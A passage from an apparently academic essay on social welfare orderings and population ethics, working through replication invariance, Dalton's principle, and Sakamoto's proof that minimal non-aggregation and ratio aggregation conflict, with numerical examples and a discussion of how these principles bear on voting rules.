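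for all such u and w and every whole number k. There are no goods to copy here, because a distribution already records what each person ends up with. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, give the example of two people who have either 1 and 5 or 2 and 3. Anyone who considers the first distribution at least as good as the second must make the same judgment about three copies of each.

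The axiom applies only to comparisons between populations of the same size. Total utilitarianism ranks distributions by the sum of welfare, so it ranks two people at 3 above one person at 5. Average utilitarianism uses the mean and gives the opposite ranking. But the two views give the same ranking whenever the populations are equal in size, so both are replication-invariant for the same reason as the sum rule. Leximin is also replication-invariant.

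### Dalton's population principle

The axiom comes from the measurement of inequality. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, proposed that inequality stays the same if the number of people at every income level grows in the same proportion. Dalton defined inequality as the total welfare that an equal split of income would produce, divided by actual total welfare. Copying everyone multiplies both totals by the same number, so the ratio does not change.

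Suppose a person's welfare is the base-10 logarithm of their income. With incomes of 10 and 1,000, total welfare is 1 + 3 = 4. An equal split would give each person 505 and raise the total to 5.41. Inequality, measured as the ratio of the second total to the first, is 1.35. With two people at each income, the totals are 8 and 10.81, and inequality is still 1.35.

Dalton reports that seven statistical measures pass this test. Whether one of them, the average difference between all possible pairs of incomes, passes depends on which pairs are counted. Incomes of 10 and 30 form one pair, with a difference of 20. With two people at each income, two of the six pairs have no difference, so the average falls to 13.3. If we average over all n² ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves, the result is 10 in both cases.

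Dalton's principle is stronger than replication invariance because it also covers comparisons between populations of different sizes. Any measure that satisfies it ranks copied distributions in the same order as the originals, but some measures preserve that order and still violate the principle. For example, the sum of squared deviations from the mean doubles when every person is duplicated, which violates Dalton's principle, but duplicating two populations of equal size doesn't change how they rank against each other.

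### Two principles about trade-offs

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should not wait for the match to end, whether a million or a hundred million people are watching. But it also seems wrong to impose large losses on nearly everyone to spare one person a trivial loss.

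Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, showed that these two judgments are hard to combine. Anyone who accepts replication invariance and denies that tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person has to give that person full priority. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, a paper revised in 2025, develops the conflict with two principles:

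- Minimal non-aggregation: there are a poverty level, a higher affluence level, a large amount and a small amount for which the following holds. If one of the worst-off people gains at least the large amount and stays at or below the poverty level, while the best-off people each lose at most the small amount and stay at or above the affluence level, the result is at least as good as before, however many people lose.
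- Ratio aggregation: there are a proportion below 100%, a large amount and a small amount for which the following holds. If at least that proportion of the population each gain at least the large amount, while one person loses at most the small amount, the result is at least as good as before.

(Sakamoto's formula for the first principle requires the person to be the worst off after the gain, but the proofs apply it to people who were among the worst off before it.)

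The contradiction also uses two standard conditions. Weak Pareto means that one distribution is better than another if everyone is better off in the first. Transitivity means that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w.

### How copying produces a contradiction

Suppose the poverty level is 10 and the affluence level is 80. A gain of 2 to one of the worst off justifies a loss of 1 to each of the best off. A gain of 50 to at least 80% of the population justifies a loss of 3 to one person. Consider three distributions for five people:

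| Distribution | One person | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 200 |
| B | 4 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 150 |

Moving from B to C takes 3 from one person and gives 50 to each of the other four, who are 80% of the population. Ratio aggregation implies that C is at least as good as B. Replication invariance extends this ranking from five people to 500, so 100C is at least as good as 100B.

In 100A, 100 people have 2 and 400 people have 200. Suppose we raise one of the poor from 2 to 4 and take 1 from each of the rich. By minimal non-aggregation, the result is at least as good. We then do the same for each of the other poor people in turn. After 100 steps, all the poor have 4 and all the rich have 100, which is 100B. By transitivity, 100B is at least as good as 100A.

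It follows that 100C is at least as good as 100A. But everyone is better off in 100A, where the poor have 2 instead of 1 and the rich have 200 instead of 150. By weak Pareto, 100A is better than 100C, which is a contradiction.

Each step takes 1 from each rich person, and there is one step for each of the 100 poor people, so each rich person loses 100 in total. By replication invariance, the verdict on the 500 also holds for the original five, so a gain of 2 to one person justifies a loss of 100 to each of the other four. With 1,000 copies and rich people who start at 1,100, the same gain would justify a loss of 1,000 each.

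The proof works for any amounts in the two principles. Suppose ratio aggregation permits a loss of only 1 at a time. Moving from B to C then takes three rounds, in which the four others gain a total of 150 and reach 250. If they start at 300 in A, 200 copies bring them down to 100 in B, and everyone is again worse off in C than in A.

Sakamoto's two proofs each need an additional assumption. The first gives the gains to different people in each round, so it has to restrict how the amounts relate to each other. The second assumes the Pigou–Dalton principle, that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person does not make things worse as long as it does not reverse their positions. Ratio aggregation makes both assumptions unnecessary, since the same four people can gain in every round.

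The Pigou–Dalton principle does matter if the acceptable loss can depend on the starting distribution, as in the weaker condition that Fleurbaey and colleagues use. They describe an ordering that satisfies this condition and all the others except Pigou–Dalton. It counts the people below each of a series of evenly spaced thresholds, starting with the lowest, so a loss is always acceptable if it is too small to push anyone below a threshold.

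Restricting minimal non-aggregation to cases where many badly off people gain would not help. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that replication invariance makes priority for one such person equivalent to priority for several, because copying the population turns one person among five into ten among 50.

### Giving up replication invariance

Without replication invariance, C being at least as good as B does not imply that 100C is at least as good as 100B. Ratio aggregation still applies to the 500 people, but it now requires 400 of them to gain 50 each for every person who loses 3. Once all 100 poor people have lost 3, the 400 rich people have gained 5,000 each, so there is no conflict with weak Pareto.

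This works only if the principle refers to a proportion of the population. Sakamoto proves that a principle that refers to a fixed number of people leads to a contradiction even without replication invariance. If gains of 50 to any four people justify a loss of 3 to one person, each of the 100 poor can lose 3 in turn while a different four of the rich gain 50. These changes lead directly from 100B to 100C.

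The geometric Gini is an ordering that violates replication invariance. It multiplies the welfare of the best-off person by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4 and so on, and adds the results, so the worst-off person always has more weight than everyone else combined. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but when everyone is duplicated, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues think it might make sense to care more about inequality in a larger population, but they find replication invariance too compelling to give up.

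Sakamoto objects that such orderings neglect most people when the population is large. Suppose each person's weight is 1.01 times that of the next better-off person. Then everyone above the 1,000 worst off has, in total, less than half a percent of the worst-off person's weight. In a population of a million, the ordering would reject a change that lowers one person from 100 to 90 and raises 999,000 people from 100 to 300. It therefore violates ratio aggregation.

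Sakamoto instead recommends a family of orderings that combine poverty with average welfare. The simplest ranks distributions by

λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average of all uᵢ),

where uᵢ is person i's welfare, θ is a poverty line and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that may depend on the size of the population. Suppose λ is 0.2. If a person gains 4 and stays below the line, the score rises by at least 0.8, while a loss of 1 to everyone else lowers it by less than 0.8, however many people there are. If a poor person loses 4 in a population of five or more, the score falls by at most 1.44, while a gain of 5 to 80% of the population raises it by at least 3.2.

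Sakamoto recommends these orderings because they can satisfy both principles along with Pigou–Dalton, and because a planner only has to choose the weight and the poverty line. One intended use is deciding whether to pay for expensive drugs that greatly help a few patients with rare diseases.

Sakamoto also acknowledges a drawback, using an example named after Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. In a large population, one person could have a welfare of −100 and everyone else 200, or that person could have 0 and everyone else 100. With a poverty line of 0 and λ = 0.2, the ordering ranks the first outcome higher, with scores of about 140 and 80. Capping how much each person's welfare can add to the average would prevent this, but further gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

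Another problem arises when many people are poor. With a poverty line of 10 and λ = 0.2, the ordering ranks A above B for five people, by 126.7 to 63.4. Copying the population leaves the averages unchanged but multiplies the total shortfall below the poverty line. With 160 or more copies, the ordering ranks B above A, even though at 160 copies, moving from A to B means that 640 people lose 100 each so that 160 people can gain 2 each.

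Like Sakamoto's formula, any ordering that satisfies minimal non-aggregation and transitivity has to approve similar trades in large populations, because the steps from 100A to 100B used only those two conditions. Giving up replication invariance removes the contradiction, but these orderings still have to approve such trades.

In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018), Asheim and Zuber are more willing to give up replication invariance, and favour orderings that weight people by rank. They note that the evaluation of a policy then depends on people it does not affect. For example, the geometric Gini ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), but if a third person has 7 either way, it ranks (5, 5, 7) above (3, 7, 10), by 37 to 36. Sakamoto's simplest ordering can depend on the number of unaffected people, but not on their welfare.

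### Giving up one of the two principles

Anyone who keeps replication invariance can reject minimal non-aggregation. They can then rank outcomes by total welfare or use prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. One version of prioritarianism adds up the square roots of people's welfare. Raising one person from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the total, but taking 1 from each of 400 people at 10,000 subtracts slightly more than 2. With enough viewers, these orderings rank it better to leave Jones in the transmitter room until the match is over.

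Another option is to restrict aggregation. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe an ordering that first minimises the total shortfall below a poverty line and uses a prioritarian total only to break ties. It is replication-invariant, satisfies minimal non-aggregation, and allows trade-offs among people below the line. But with a poverty line of 10, it would favour raising one person from 9 to 9.1 even if that meant lowering a million people from 1,000 to 10.

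Under leximin, which allows no aggregation at all, the smallest gain to the worst-off person justifies any loss to others who remain better off. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only option for comparing populations of equal size if we assume replication invariance, anonymity, a stronger form of Pareto, and non-aggregation without the poverty and affluence levels. This stronger form of non-aggregation requires that, for every gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that the gain outweighs however many people bear it, as long as they all remain better off than the person who gains.

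Asheim and Zuber consider a sacrifice by the present generation that would benefit every future generation equally. If all generations would otherwise be equally well off, prioritarianism recommends the sacrifice when there are enough future generations, while leximin never does.

I think minimal non-aggregation is the weakest premise. Scanlon's example is persuasive because each viewer loses 15 minutes only once. If 100 people needed rescuing one after another, each viewer would lose 25 hours, and it is much less clear that the number of viewers would still be irrelevant. The principle doesn't account for this accumulation because it applies to each step separately.

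A defender can answer that only the total loss to each person should count. This is close to the complaint model, which Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute to Scanlon and Thomas Nagel. In a simple version, a person's complaint about a distribution is the amount they would gain from the alternative, and the distribution with the smaller largest complaint is better. Each step from 100A to 100B is then an improvement, because it reduces the largest complaint from 2 to 1. But in a direct comparison, 100A is better than 100B, because the rich would lose 100 each and the poor would gain only 2 each. The model satisfies both principles and replication invariance but violates transitivity.

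### Does the conflict affect voting rules?

Most ballots contain no information about the size of gains or about who is badly off. Suppose 99 voters rank a above b and one voter ranks b above a. The one voter may face severe pain, as Jones does, while the others would lose only a few minutes of television. Or the one voter may have a slight preference while the others have a great deal at stake. The ballots are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat the cases alike and get one of them wrong. Giving up homogeneity would not help, because both cases have 100 voters.

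The conflict matters more when ballots contain utilities that we can compare between people. The sum rule violates minimal non-aggregation, and leximin violates ratio aggregation. Under the Nash rule, small losses also add up. Raising one person's utility from 1 to 2 doubles the product of utilities, but lowering 69 people's utilities from 100 to 99 more than halves it.

Even then, homogeneity does not make the two principles incompatible for a rule that only has to choose. Suppose the options are the sequence from 100A to 100B, with 100C added at the end. If both principles require strict improvements and apply whatever other options are available, each option is worse than the next and 100C is worse than 100A, so no option is acceptable. But homogeneity only compares choices from the same set of outcomes, so it doesn't require a rule to choose consistently when options are added or removed.

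Fleurbaey and colleagues use a version of the complaint model to show how a rule can exploit this. The rule measures each person's complaint as how far they fall short of the best they could get under any available option. It then minimizes the largest complaint, breaking ties by the next largest. Copying the voters does not change its choice, and it can satisfy both principles when there are only two options. From the whole sequence, the simple version chooses the distribution in which only one poor person has gained. If only this distribution and the next one in the sequence are available, it chooses the next one, because the second poor person's complaint of 2 is now larger than any complaint of the rich. So removing options the rule did not choose changes its choice. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable.
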